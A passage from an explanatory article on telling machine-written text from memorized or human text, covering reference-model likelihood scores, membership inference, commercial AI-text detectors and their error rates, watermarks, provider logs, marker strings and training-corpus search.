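NormDetect first replaces look-alike letters and deletes invisible characters, which people can use to disguise generated text. It then combines the Binoculars score with a small classifier for each genre and calibrates a cutoff for the combined score. The classifier's eight inputs include the standard deviation of the token surprisals, because a ratio of averages doesn't show how evenly the surprise is spread. With the Falcon models, cleaning the text raised the share of generated documents caught from 41.3% to 50.5%, and the classifier raised it to 55.5%, with 8 of the 7,521 human documents wrongly flagged.

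The spread of the surprisals might help with memorized text, in which a few uncertain tokens at the start often account for most of the total surprisal. But the classifier learned from documents labeled as human-written or machine-written, so it would not have learned to treat famous texts differently unless they were common among the human examples.

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) uses the text itself as the baseline. The method shuffles the text's sentences, or its words if there is only one sentence, and compares a small model's perplexity on the text before and after shuffling, using several measures such as the ratio and the difference. Shuffling typically raises the perplexity of generated text more than that of human text. On RAID, the method wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of generated ones, while Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.5% and missed 1.7%.

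Cui and colleagues got much worse results from an adapted version on texts from the same benchmark. It wrongly flagged 26 of the 7,521 human documents and caught 12.2% of the generated ones. The adaptation may partly explain the worse results, since the method relies on score distributions fitted separately to each genre.

This method would probably classify a memorized text as machine-written too. For example, a memorized passage might have an average surprisal of 0.05 per token and sentences of 20 tokens. After shuffling, the model may need three tokens, each with a surprisal of 4, to recognize each sentence before it can continue from memory. The average surprisal then rises to about 0.64 and the perplexity from 1.05 to 1.9, an increase of 80%. The ratio of the perplexities would indicate a strong reaction to shuffling, but their difference, which is less than 1, would not.

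*Gap-K%* (2026), a membership test, cannot distinguish text generated by greedy decoding from a memorized passage that the model can reproduce the same way. The test measures how much less likely each token is than the model's most likely token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the gap is zero throughout both.

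## Comparison with a reference model

A second language model gives a more direct estimate of how likely a text should be than entropy, altered copies or compressed size. The reference score is the difference between the log-probabilities that two models give to the same text:

score(x) = log P_M(x) − log P_ref(x)

Here M is the target model and ref is the reference model. The score divided by the number of tokens is the reference's average surprisal minus the target's, so a positive score means the target predicts the text better. Duan and colleagues use the same quantity with the sign reversed and take a low value as evidence of membership.

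The subtraction should cancel whatever makes a text easy for any model to predict. A list that counts upward has a low surprisal under both models, so its score is near zero. The score is also the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the theorem, with the reference model's probability in place of the unknown P_Q(x).

### What different references cancel

Comparing the target with an unrelated model, such as another developer's model of similar size, cancels the effects of formulaic wording and of any text that both models learned. Comparing it with a model trained the same way but without the text in question cancels nearly everything except that text's effect. Comparing it with an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the target saved partway through training, cancels the effect of what the target had learned by then.

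The table shows how an unrelated reference might treat four texts. The numbers are invented average surprisals per token.

| Text | Target | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous speech, with many copies in both models' training data | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Obscure manual, with many copies in the target's training data only | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Essay by the target | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Essay by a third model | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

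A cutoff on the target's surprisal alone would flag both the speech and the manual. The reference score does not flag the speech, but it stays high for both the manual and the target's own essay. Comparison with the reference model partly cancels the signal from the third model's essay, because both models predict generated text fairly well.

An ordinary article that neither model trained on might have a surprisal of 2.80 under both, for a score of 0. If the target had trained on it once, its surprisal under the target might fall to 2.78, for a score of 0.02. Both essays score higher than 0.02, so a membership test would rank them above an article the target did train on.

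A score as high as 2.4 suggests memorization, since the target's own essays would reach it only if the reference predicted them very badly. But if the training data contained fewer copies of the manual, its surprisal under the target might be 2.2 and its score 0.6, the same as the essay's.

Whether the two models' surprisals should cancel out for the speech depends on what the score is meant to detect. The target model trained on the speech, so a membership test that scores it 0.1 fails to identify it as training data. A reference model trained without any copy of the speech might give it a surprisal of 2.6, which would raise the score to 2.2.

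### Why the target's own text keeps a positive score

The positive score of the target's essay is no accident of the invented numbers. If the target samples texts at temperature 1, text x comes up with probability P_M(x), so the average score is

Σ P_M(x) × [log P_M(x) − log P_ref(x)]

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target and the reference, written D(M‖ref). It is the extra surprisal, averaged over the target's texts, from scoring them with the reference instead of the target. It can't be negative, because log z is never more than z − 1:

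−D(M‖ref) = Σ P_M(x) × log [P_ref(x) / P_M(x)] ≤ Σ [P_ref(x) − P_M(x)] ≤ 0

The KL divergence of the target model from the reference model is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give every text the same probability. So no other model predicts the target's output better, on average, than the target does.

In the textbook's four-word example, the target gives the words probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the reference gives each word 0.25, words drawn from the target have an average surprisal of 1.386 under the reference and 1.214 under the target, so the average score is 0.172. A single word can still score below zero. The least likely word, "that", scores log(0.08/0.25), or −1.14. But over 200 such positions the expected total is about 34, so the few negative scores hardly matter.

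A better reference removes this effect only if it also resembles the target more closely. A reference identical to the target would remove it completely, but every training text would then score zero too.

The same algebra gives the average score for texts from any source S, human or machine:

average score = D(S‖ref) − D(S‖M)

So the score measures which of the two models is closer to the source of the text. Text from the reference has a negative average score, unless the two models agree. Text from a third model scores high if that model resembles the target more than it resembles the reference. Human text averages about zero if the two models predict human writing equally well, and more than zero if the target predicts it better.

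The guarantee for the target's own text holds only at temperature 1. Suppose the target gives two possible words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1. At temperature 1, the average score is 0.31. Greedy decoding always picks the first word, which scores log(0.6/0.9), or −0.41. Text the target generates at a low temperature can therefore score below zero if the reference gives the likely words even higher probabilities.

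### The reference score on generated text

In Naseh and Mireshghallah's experiment, the target was GPT-Neo and the members were always the same human texts. These are the AUCs of the reference test, which ranks members against non-members from six sources:

| Source of the non-members | Wikipedia | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.606 | 0.655 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B (the target) | 0.061 | 0.430 |
| Pythia | 0.409 | 0.761 |
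| Llama 2 7B | 0.559 | 0.908 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.593 | 0.924 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.613 | 0.892 |

On Wikipedia, a training article outranks one of the target's own continuations about 6 times in 100 with the reference, compared with 24 times in 100 with the plain loss, so the reference made the confusion worse. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between the target's text and its training articles grew from about 1.0 to 2.2 standard deviations. This is probably because some subjects are harder than others, which makes the plain loss a noisier test. The reference removes much of that shared variation, which makes the target's advantage on its own text easier to detect.

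On Wikipedia, the correction brings the AUCs for text by Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 to within 0.013 of the human baseline, whereas the plain loss gave 0.198 and 0.387. On arXiv, the same two models' text produces AUCs of 0.924 and 0.892, far above the baseline of 0.655. Generated text there scores as much less like training data than unseen human papers do, so the close match on Wikipedia may be luck.

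The choice of reference model probably explains part of this. Naseh and Mireshghallah don't name theirs, but they used Duan and colleagues' code and recommended settings, and Duan and colleagues used StableLM-Base-Alpha-3B-v2. That model was trained on more than a trillion tokens, with an emphasis on filtered web text. If GPT-Neo predicts scientific papers better than StableLM does, by a wider margin than on Wikipedia, then all human papers gain on this score, whether or not they were in the training data. The AUC against human non-members would barely change, but the AUC against generated text would rise for every generator. The table shows this pattern, with an arXiv baseline only 0.05 higher than the Wikipedia one and AUCs for the five generators 0.28 to 0.37 higher.

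Of the four other generators, Pythia produces the text with the lowest AUC on both datasets. Pythia and GPT-Neo both trained on the Pile, so Pythia's writing is probably closer to the target's than Llama's or GPT-3.5's is. This agrees with the formula for a third model, although nobody has measured the divergences.

### Finding a suitable reference

Duan and colleagues say that the reference model should be trained on the same kind of data as the target model, but on largely different documents. They add that this is hard to arrange because developers collect much of the same web data. StableLM's training data included parts of the Pile, and therefore many of the texts whose membership it was supposed to help determine.

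They chose StableLM after trying eight reference models. With the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model as the target, the AUC on Wikipedia ranged from 0.510 with DistilGPT2 to 0.579 with StableLM. They suggest that StableLM did best because its large training corpus let it match the target's loss on non-members, while the target overfitted some of the members. Averaging the scores from all the references also performed poorly, perhaps partly because the models split text into different tokens, which means their per-token averages aren't strictly comparable.

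A reference model can reverse the ranking if it has trained more heavily on the members than the target has. One of the eight reference models, SILO, had made several passes over a corpus that included posts from the forum Hacker News. On Hacker News posts, using SILO as the reference gave an AUC of 0.398 with the smallest Pythia target and 0.453 with the largest.

The reference model can also be a smaller model from the same family. Koike and colleagues tried this for detecting generated text, for example with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model as the reference for the 70-billion-parameter one. Across eight genres and three generators, the AUCs ranged from 0.126 to 0.978. The lowest was for recipes generated by the larger Llama model, although the plain loss had identified those recipes almost perfectly.

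An AUC of 0.126 means that human recipes usually scored higher than the target's own. This is consistent with the divergence argument, which implies only that the target's text has an average score above zero when sampled at temperature 1. Human text can average even higher if the large model predicts it much better than the small one does. Two chat models from the same family may also predict each other's recipes about equally well, which would keep the scores of the generated recipes low.

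The 24 AUCs in this experiment average 0.63, fairly close to the 0.5 expected if the score were unrelated to machine authorship. But some of them are far above 0.5 and others far below. A reference model that scores human and generated text about equally in one genre could fail badly in another.

### Training a reference on the target's output

One way to reduce the divergence D(M‖ref) is to train the reference model to imitate the target model M. The reference's average loss on samples from M equals M's entropy plus this divergence. Training the reference doesn't change M's entropy, so any reduction in the average loss comes from a smaller divergence.

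Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, build a reference this way, although they do it to find training data and don't mention the confusion with generated text. Their targets are models that someone has fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on a small private dataset. The method has three steps:

1. Take short passages from a public dataset on a similar subject, and have the target continue them.
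2. Fine-tune the original model, from before the private training, on these continuations. The result is the reference.
3. Slightly paraphrase the text under examination, and measure how much its probability falls under each model. A larger fall under the target than under the reference is evidence of membership.

The tester needs the target's probabilities and permission to fine-tune the original model, but no private data. A thousand queries worked about as well as 10,000. Prompts on unrelated subjects reduced performance by 3.6% at most.

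Across four target models and three datasets, the method had an average AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.584 for the plain loss. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 46.9% of members on average. The target models were trained for up to ten passes over their private data, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would detect a text that appeared only once in a large model's original training.

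All the members and non-members in these tests came from ordinary datasets, so it is unknown how the method handles text generated by the target, though the divergence argument predicts an improvement. As the reference becomes more similar to the target, the average log-probability score of generated text should approach zero, whether the text came from the target or another model.

If the target reproduces a passage from its private data in step 1, the reference trains on that passage too, which partly cancels the evidence that the target memorized it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) raises a similar objection, that the generated data may carry over too many features of the training data. The method works best if the reference learns the target's style and subject but not its particular documents. The target is most likely to reproduce the texts it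 memorized most heavily, so the evidence for those texts is also the most likely to cancel.

### Training with and without the text

A reference trained without the text addresses a different question, namely what difference the text made. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

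Accuracy is the share of tokens in x for which the model's top guess is correct. A single pair of models, one trained with the text and one without, isn't enough to measure the text's effect, because random differences between training runs are usually larger than the effect of one document. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the other 300. The ranking of documents was fairly stable with about 100 or more models.

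An announcement in all capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that were not. A news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. A formulaic notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because many nearly identical notices remained in the data. These models made 60 passes over their data, so the scores are much higher than they would be after ordinary training.

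Because the texts each model trains on are chosen at random, a large difference shows that training on the text caused it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) likewise attributes a large difference to explicit exposure. A small difference is harder to interpret. Among documents with near copies, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of copies and counterfactual memorization, so texts with more copies tended to have lower scores.

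This does not contradict the finding that repetition causes memorization, because the measure removes only one copy of a text at a time. Suppose a text occurs 50 times in the dataset. A model trained on a random quarter of the data, excluding one particular copy, still sees about 12 of the other 49. It predicts the text almost as well as one that also trained on that copy. Measuring the effect of the text as a whole would require finding and removing every copy, including slightly altered ones.

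Cost is the other obstacle, as the 128 reference models behind each of Hayes and colleagues' attacks illustrate.

This kind of reference should reduce the problem for the target's own text, but not remove it. Two models trained the same way on similar data are more alike than two unrelated models, so D(M‖ref) is smaller. It isn't zero, because the models still differ in their starting parameters, data and order of training. A text that appeared only once in training also has only a small effect on the model, and it is unclear whether that effect is larger or smaller than the remaining D(M‖ref).

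Zhang and colleagues also measured how much training on one document changes a model's accuracy on another, which they call counterfactual influence. In the strongest case, a news article's copy in the test data differed only in having "http" instead of "https" in its web address. They then examined 24,576 articles generated by Grover, a news-writing model, and found fewer strong influences than among the human test articles. Their experiment covered only part of Grover's training data, so it may have missed some sources. A strong influence can help identify which document made a text familiar, but it would appear for both the human original and a machine's copy of it.

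### Earlier checkpoints and repeated training runs

For a fine-tuned model, the easiest reference to use is often the same model before fine-tuning, because it requires no extra training. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) describes an attack of this kind. In a comparison by Fu and colleagues, its average AUC was 0.698, compared with 0.584 for the plain loss. Comparing against the original model cancels out the high likelihood of famous texts that it had already memorized.

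But fine-tuning on news summaries makes all news summaries easier to predict, including ones outside the training data. Fu and colleagues also tried a reference model fine-tuned on the public dataset that supplies the prompts for their own method. This raised the average AUC to 0.749, presumably because the public texts were on a similar subject, so the reference model had also partly adapted to it. Text written by the fine-tuned model poses the same problem, since it reflects the new style and should on average be more likely under that model than under the original.

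Some developers also publish checkpoints from the original training run, along with the exact order of the data. A tester can then compare a document's loss just before and just after the model trained on it. If the loss drops more than it does for similar documents that weren't used in that stretch of training, this is good evidence that training on the document, or on a near copy in the same stretch, lowered the loss. Duan and colleagues found that membership tests worked noticeably better on documents the model had trained on recently. The comparison is of little use for closed models, whose developers publish neither the checkpoints nor the data order.

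Kuditipudi (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, uses the order of a model's training data to determine whether a text came from that model. Models tend to memorize later training data more strongly, much as the newer writing on a palimpsest, a reused parchment, shows more clearly than the old. Kuditipudi tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six, the likelihoods of the original training examples were correlated with the training order, with p-values of about 10^-8 or less, so the effect of the order usually survives further training.

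To test a text, Kuditipudi repeats the last phase of the target model's training, for example the last 1%, with the same data in a different order. The resulting reference models have trained on the same documents as the target, so a memorized speech should be about equally likely under all the models. A text that the target wrote should tend to be most likely under the target, because it also reflects chance effects of that model's training run.

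This comparison can separate text that the target wrote from familiar human text, which an unrelated reference can't do reliably. Suppose a tester has the target and 19 repeated runs, and a person wrote the text without using any of them. If the original order was also random, the target has the same 1 in 20 chance as each of the other runs of giving the text the highest likelihood, however famous the text is and however often it occurs in the training data.

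The test requires the training data, a checkpoint from near the end of training and enough computing power for the repeated runs, so in practice only the developer or users of a fully open model can run it. It also can't show whether a text was in the training data, since every run has trained on the same documents. And it can't distinguish a memorized speech from the target model's word-for-word copy of it.

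## Judging whether a human or a machine wrote a text

A screenshot that spread online in April 2023 showed GPTZero, a popular detector of machine-written text, labeling part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) reports that another detector, ZeroGPT, labeled it the same way, and that passages from the Bible had similar results. At the time, GPTZero combined a neural network with two measurements, perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much the sentences vary in length and structure.

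Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, explained that many language models train on the Constitution repeatedly and learn to generate similar text, and that GPTZero predicts which texts a language model is likely to generate. His explanation is right about the score, as is Hans and colleagues' similar defense of Binoculars. But GPTZero's on-screen message was about who wrote the text, and a teacher who sees it next to a student's essay will read it that way. Tian told Ars Technica that he didn't want people to punish students with his tool, though GPTZero advertised itself as "built for educators".

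### Predictable writing that nobody has memorized

Fame may not be the only reason the Constitution scored so low, because formal legal prose is predictable even when it isn't famous. Patent claims, the sentences that define what a patent protects, give an idea of how much style alone can lower the score. European patent law requires them to be clear and concise, which leaves the drafter little freedom.

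*The Perplexity Trap* (Banerjee, 2026) tested three zero-shot detectors, which need no training on labeled examples, on 500 granted European telecom patents and 500 machine-written counterparts. At the level of claims, Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 61.3% of the human texts, Binoculars 78.3% and DetectGPT 80.5%. The main tests used small scoring models that fit on a consumer graphics card, but the detectors also failed with the larger models their inventors had used. On patents for medicines, organic compounds and wind turbines, the average false positive rate was 84.6%.

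Most of these errors are probably due to predictable writing. Patents are public once granted, so the scoring models may have trained on some of them, but seeing a text once in training barely lowers its loss. Familiarity could still contribute a little, since a patent's description often repeats its claims almost word for word.

The remedy for a false flag depends on its cause. A cutoff set on human patent claims would wrongly flag few of them, although it would also miss more of the generated ones. Setting the cutoff on similar texts doesn't work for a famous text. A cutoff set on eighteenth-century legal documents would probably still flag the Constitution, because models have memorized it and not the others.

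Banerjee also tried a classifier that uses seven measures of linguistic complexity instead of likelihood. It was right 74.0% of the time, 13 percentage points better than perplexity alone at a comparable setting. But it wrongly flagged 28.1% of the human texts as machine-written, an error rate far too high to base an accusation on.

Detectors can also mistake the work of people writing in a second language for machine-generated text. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays that all seven flagged as machine-written had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, perplexity rose and the average share of essays flagged as machine-written fell sharply. *Who Wrote This?* concludes that human writing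 has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth revision write very differently. The probability of a text in human writing, P_Q(x), therefore depends on which humans might have written it.

### Classifiers trained on examples

Most commercial detectors now use a neural network that learns from texts labeled as human or machine-written. Such a classifier doesn't have to calculate how likely a language model thinks the text is. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how they trained one:

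1. Train a first version on human documents and on "mirrors", which are texts that a language model writes to match each human document in subject and length.
2. Run it on a pool of about 28 million human documents and collect those that it wrongly flags.
3. Generate mirrors for these as well, add the documents and their mirrors to the training data, and train again.

The second and third steps, called hard negative mining, concentrate training on human writing that is easy to mistake for a machine's. Pangram, which sells this classifier, argues in *How does Pangram work?* that ChatGPT's familiarity with a historical document "could never cause" a false positive, because the classifier relies on style instead of predicting the next word. This is a good reason to expect fewer such errors, but "never" is too strong, because generated text tends to be predictable and a network trained to recognize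 it could learn features that correlate with predictability.

Two independent tests give error rates for the main commercial detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from six genres, including novels, news, résumés and product reviews, and a matching set from each of four models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude 4 models. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words, written by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Its machine-written passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote one set from a simple prompt and another after reading five passages by an author whose style it had to imitate.

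| Detector | Jabarian and Imas: human text flagged | Jabarian and Imas: machine text missed, by generator | Epoch AI: human text flagged | Epoch AI: missed, simple prompt | Epoch AI: missed, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

The columns for Jabarian and Imas use a cutoff of 0.5 on each detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1. Epoch AI used each detector's own verdict.

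These false positive rates are far below those of the zero-shot detectors on patents, though neither test included patents. A detector that makes no errors on 1,992 passages could still have a true error rate of about 0.15%, and one that makes none on 495 passages could have a rate of about 0.6%. Passages of under 50 words were harder. Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of restaurant reviews of that length, and GPTZero flagged 3.3%.

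Detectors' bigger weakness is now missing machine-written text, at least when someone tries to avoid detection. In Epoch AI's test, each detector missed about a quarter or more of the machine-written scientific passages that imitated an author, and Pangram missed 48% of those by Gemini. When Jabarian and Imas ran machine-written texts through StealthGPT, a rewriting tool sold to evade detection, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

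Training on examples doesn't guarantee good results. An older open-source classifier, trained on GPT-2 output, flagged 95% of the human passages at the same cutoff of 0.5. It also isn't clear how much of GPTZero's improvement came from abandoning likelihood. Epoch AI says GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, but GPTZero describes its current technology as "end-to-end deep learning".

### Classifiers that know the human texts

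A classifier can memorize its training texts. If its training data included the Constitution labeled as human, it may classify the Constitution correctly for that reason alone, which wouldn't show that it can correctly classify a student essay outside that data. A classifier that had memorized its examples would do best on the most famous human texts, where a likelihood detector does worst.

Neither test rules this out. Jabarian and Imas took human passages written before 2020 from public datasets, and Epoch AI chose text by well-known writers from before 2022. Both used older text because it is almost certainly free of AI writing, but Pangram trains on human text from 2021 and earlier for the same reason. Some of the test passages may therefore have been in the detectors' training data. Emi and Spero worried about this in their own comparison with competitors, so they copied some of the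 test documents by hand from individual websites.

Testing on text that appeared after training avoids the problem. *RepreGuard* (2025) presents a detector that measures Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to a prediction, as it processes a text. The detector learns from labeled examples which pattern of activations goes with generated text. To check for memorization, the study tested it on 2,000 Reddit posts from a dataset released in 2025, after Llama's training data ended. On average, it classified 95.8% of them as human.

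The study takes this as evidence that memorization doesn't influence the detector. That conclusion goes too far, because the study didn't compare the posts with older ones from the same forum and assumed that people wrote all of them. If some of the posts were machine-written, the actual false positive rate is lower than 4%. If the detector flags only 1% of older posts, familiarity does help it.

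*Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blog post by someone who runs a romance book community, avoids the doubt about authorship by using 45 old books that had no digital edition. The blogger scanned them and ran all 2.9 million words through Pangram. Out of 8,029 segments, Pangram marked only those containing tables that the text-recognition software, itself an AI model, had invented on blank pages as AI or AI-assisted.

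This is good evidence that Pangram doesn't need to have seen a book to recognize it as human. With no errors in 8,029 segments, the true error rate is probably below about 1 in 2,700, and Pangram's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with that. But the segments come from only 45 books, all of them old. Current human writing may be harder to recognize, since people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it.

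The post also describes the advertised rate as the chance that a person wrote a flagged text, which is a different quantity. If 1,000 texts in a million are machine-written and the detector catches 98% of them, it correctly flags 980. It also flags about 100 of the 999,000 human texts, so about 9% of its flags are wrong.

Texts that no language model has seen can't show whether a classifier would repeat GPTZero's mistake of labeling the Constitution machine-written, because no model has memorized them. Testing for that mistake would require texts that language models have memorized but the classifier never trained on. The easiest way to get them would be to leave some famous texts out of the classifier's training data.

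### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the provider of a model puts into its output. declaude's *How AI text watermarking works* explains a common method. At each position, the program uses a secret key and the last few words to divide the possible next words into green and red, then makes the green words a little more likely. The same word can be green after one phrase and red after another, so readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

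If half of all words are green, a 200-word text written without the key should contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. The chance of 130 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. This holds for a famous text as well as an obscure one, because the key has nothing to do with how predictable the words are. A person's copy of the Constitution should come out about half green. (In a text with a refrain, the detector should count each repeated phrase only once, since its words get the same colors every time.)

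However, a watermark only works where the model has several plausible next words. Suppose the program multiplies the odds of green words by five. If a green and a red word are equally likely, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 83%. But if the model is reciting a memorized passage and gives the correct next word, which is red, a probability of 99.9%, the combined probability of the green words rises only from 0.1% to 0.5%. The recitation therefore carries almost no watermark. A watermark detector won't mistake James Madison's writing for a machine's, but it also won't detect that a chatbot supplied a copy of it.

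Watermarks are now in wide use. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from new Claude models. Simons (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Claude's version builds on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and works through "low-stakes" choices between words. SynthID-Text selects words by a kind of tournament instead of favoring green ones, but like green-list watermarks, it depends on having alternative words to choose from. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Freshfields, its final version calls for watermarks on free-form text of more than 200 tokens.

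A strong watermark shows that the wording came largely from a model that uses that key. It doesn't show who had the ideas, or whether the user asked the model to write an essay or polish a draft. In *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) says the strength of Claude's watermark may indicate how much Claude contributed, but a weak one could also come from heavy editing of a text that Claude wrote alone.

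The absence of a detectable watermark in a text is weak evidence that a human wrote it. The text may be too short or paraphrased, or it may come from an open model whose user switched the watermark off. Testing also requires the key or a detector from the provider, and *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains that most people have neither for Claude. One reason to keep a detector private is that people could use a public one to rewrite a text until the watermark was no longer detected.

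### Providers' records of output

A provider can also store what its models write and search the records for a disputed text. This works for recited text too, because it doesn't depend on word choice. The law firm PLMJ notes that the European code describes logging as more suitable for text than for images or sound, but not sufficient by itself. Logging is optional under the code.

A long match in a chatbot's records shows that the model produced those words on a certain date. If the text is original prose and that date is earlier than any other known copy, the match is strong evidence that the disputed copy came from the model. A match is very weak evidence for a text like the Constitution, because a popular chatbot's records will contain many recitations of it that are unrelated to the disputed copy.

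The match can also mislead an investigator who doesn't look at the prompt. If someone pastes in an essay and asks for a spelling check, the model returns nearly the same essay, and the provider's records then include human-written text as model output.

Only the provider can do the search, and it has to keep users' conversations, which seriously reduces their privacy. Someone would also have to ask every provider, and models that people run on their own computers leave no central record. Exact search misses paraphrases. A search for similar meaning finds more of them, but it may also match texts by two people who wrote about the same subject.

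### Marker texts

Randomly chosen markers can show that a model trained on a particular page. A publisher generates, say, 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, and hides it in its pages before a developer collects them. Later the publisher measures the likelihood the model assigns to each of the 1,000 strings. If the model never trained on the pages, the hidden string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the highest likelihood.

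This test uses likelihood but does not confuse familiar text with generated text. The comparison strings come from the same source as the marker, and only the random choice distinguishes them from it. The test would work even if a language model had written all 1,000 strings, as long as the publisher made the random choice afterward and kept the other strings private. Kuditipudi's comparison of a model with repeated training runs relies on the same logic.

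The test requires planning ahead and access to the model's probabilities. A marker that appears only a few times may have no measurable effect on the model, and developers may remove strings that look like garbage or repeat too often. A marker that doesn't rank first is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't train on the pages. A high rank doesn't show that the developer took the text from the publisher's site, because someone else may have copied the page.

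Markers give only indirect evidence of authorship. A high rank shows that the page existed before training ended and gives a possible explanation for its low perplexity, but it doesn't show that a person wrote the page. If a disputed text contains a marker too long to guess, at least part of the text must derive from the marked page.

### Searching the training data

If the training data is public, anyone can search it for a disputed passage. Infini-gram, a search engine for collections of trillions of tokens, sorts all positions in a collection by the text that begins there. This groups all occurrences of a phrase together, so the program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, uses infini-gram to find long passages in the answers of the institute's OLMo models that appear word for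 word in the models' training data, and shows the user the matching documents.

A match with a dated corpus proves that the wording existed by that date. If the date is before modern language models, a person almost certainly wrote it. Matches in newer corpora are weaker evidence because those corpora contain a lot of generated text. Short matches are also weaker evidence, because Duan and colleagues found that even unseen articles share many short phrases with the training data. A search can also miss a text if a word was changed or the corpus has a different edition. Developers of closed models don't publish their corpora, although a search of public web data may find the same documents.

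A hypothetical example shows how much finding a text match can add to the evidence from low perplexity. Suppose an editor has 10,000 passages, of which 9,000 are new human writing, 500 were copied by people from well-known works, and 500 are model output. Perplexity is very low for 1% of the new human writing and 90% of each of the other two groups. The editor then searches a corpus from before 2020 for matches of at least 50 words. The search finds matches for 96% of the copied passages, none of the new human writing, and 2% of the model output, where the model recited existing text.

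| Passages | New human writing | Copied by a person from a well-known work | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Low perplexity | 90 | 450 | 450 |
| Low perplexity, match | 0 | 432 | 9 |
| Low perplexity, no match | 90 | 18 | 441 |

Low perplexity rules out most of the new human writing but leaves the odds between a copied work and model output at 1 to 1. If the search finds a match, the odds become 432 to 9, or 48 to 1, in favor of a copied work. Without a match, they are about 25 to 1 in favor of model output. But 90 of the 549 unmatched passages are predictable new human writing, and 18 are copied passages that the search missed, so an editor who accused all their authors of using a model would be wrong about one time in five.

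The 48 comes from dividing 96% by 2%, and the 2% is right only if models seldom recite existing text. If all 500 model outputs came from people asking a chatbot for the text of a famous speech, the search would find nearly all of them too, and a match would leave the odds at 1 to 1. The match would still prove that the speech is older than the chatbot, but not that a person typed the copy on the editor's desk.

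Judging whether a human or a machine wrote a text takes evidence about how that particular copy was written, such as its editing history. Ars Technica mentions a student who was accused of cheating because of a detector's result. He showed an honor board his document's editing history, and the board found no evidence of cheating. An editing history isn't proof, though, because someone can retype a chatbot's answer by hand.

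## Using likelihood to flag unusual inputs

Some systems use likelihood to detect inputs that differ from a model's training data, whoever wrote them. They flag improbable inputs, which have high perplexity, and treat low-perplexity inputs as normal. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies this method to computer security. A language model trained on a system's normal logs scores each new log entry, with earlier entries as context, and the program reports an attack if the perplexity exceeds a cutoff. The key assumption is that attacks leave entries whose vocabulary, syntax or order differs from normal.

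The rule can miss two kinds of input. The first is familiar text that is harmful or out of place. If someone pasted the US Constitution into a patient's medical record, probably only the first few words would have a high surprisal. The rest would lower the record's average surprisal and make the record look more normal. The second is machine-written text, which tends to have lower perplexity than human writing, so a forged record written by a language model could pass more easily than a real one.

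### House numbers and photographs

The weakness first became widely known from work on images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models that assign a likelihood to an image, much as a language model does to a text. One model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, and expected a lower likelihood. They did the same with pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the average surprisal in bits for each number that makes up an image:

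| Model trained on | Its training images | New images of the same kind | Images of the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

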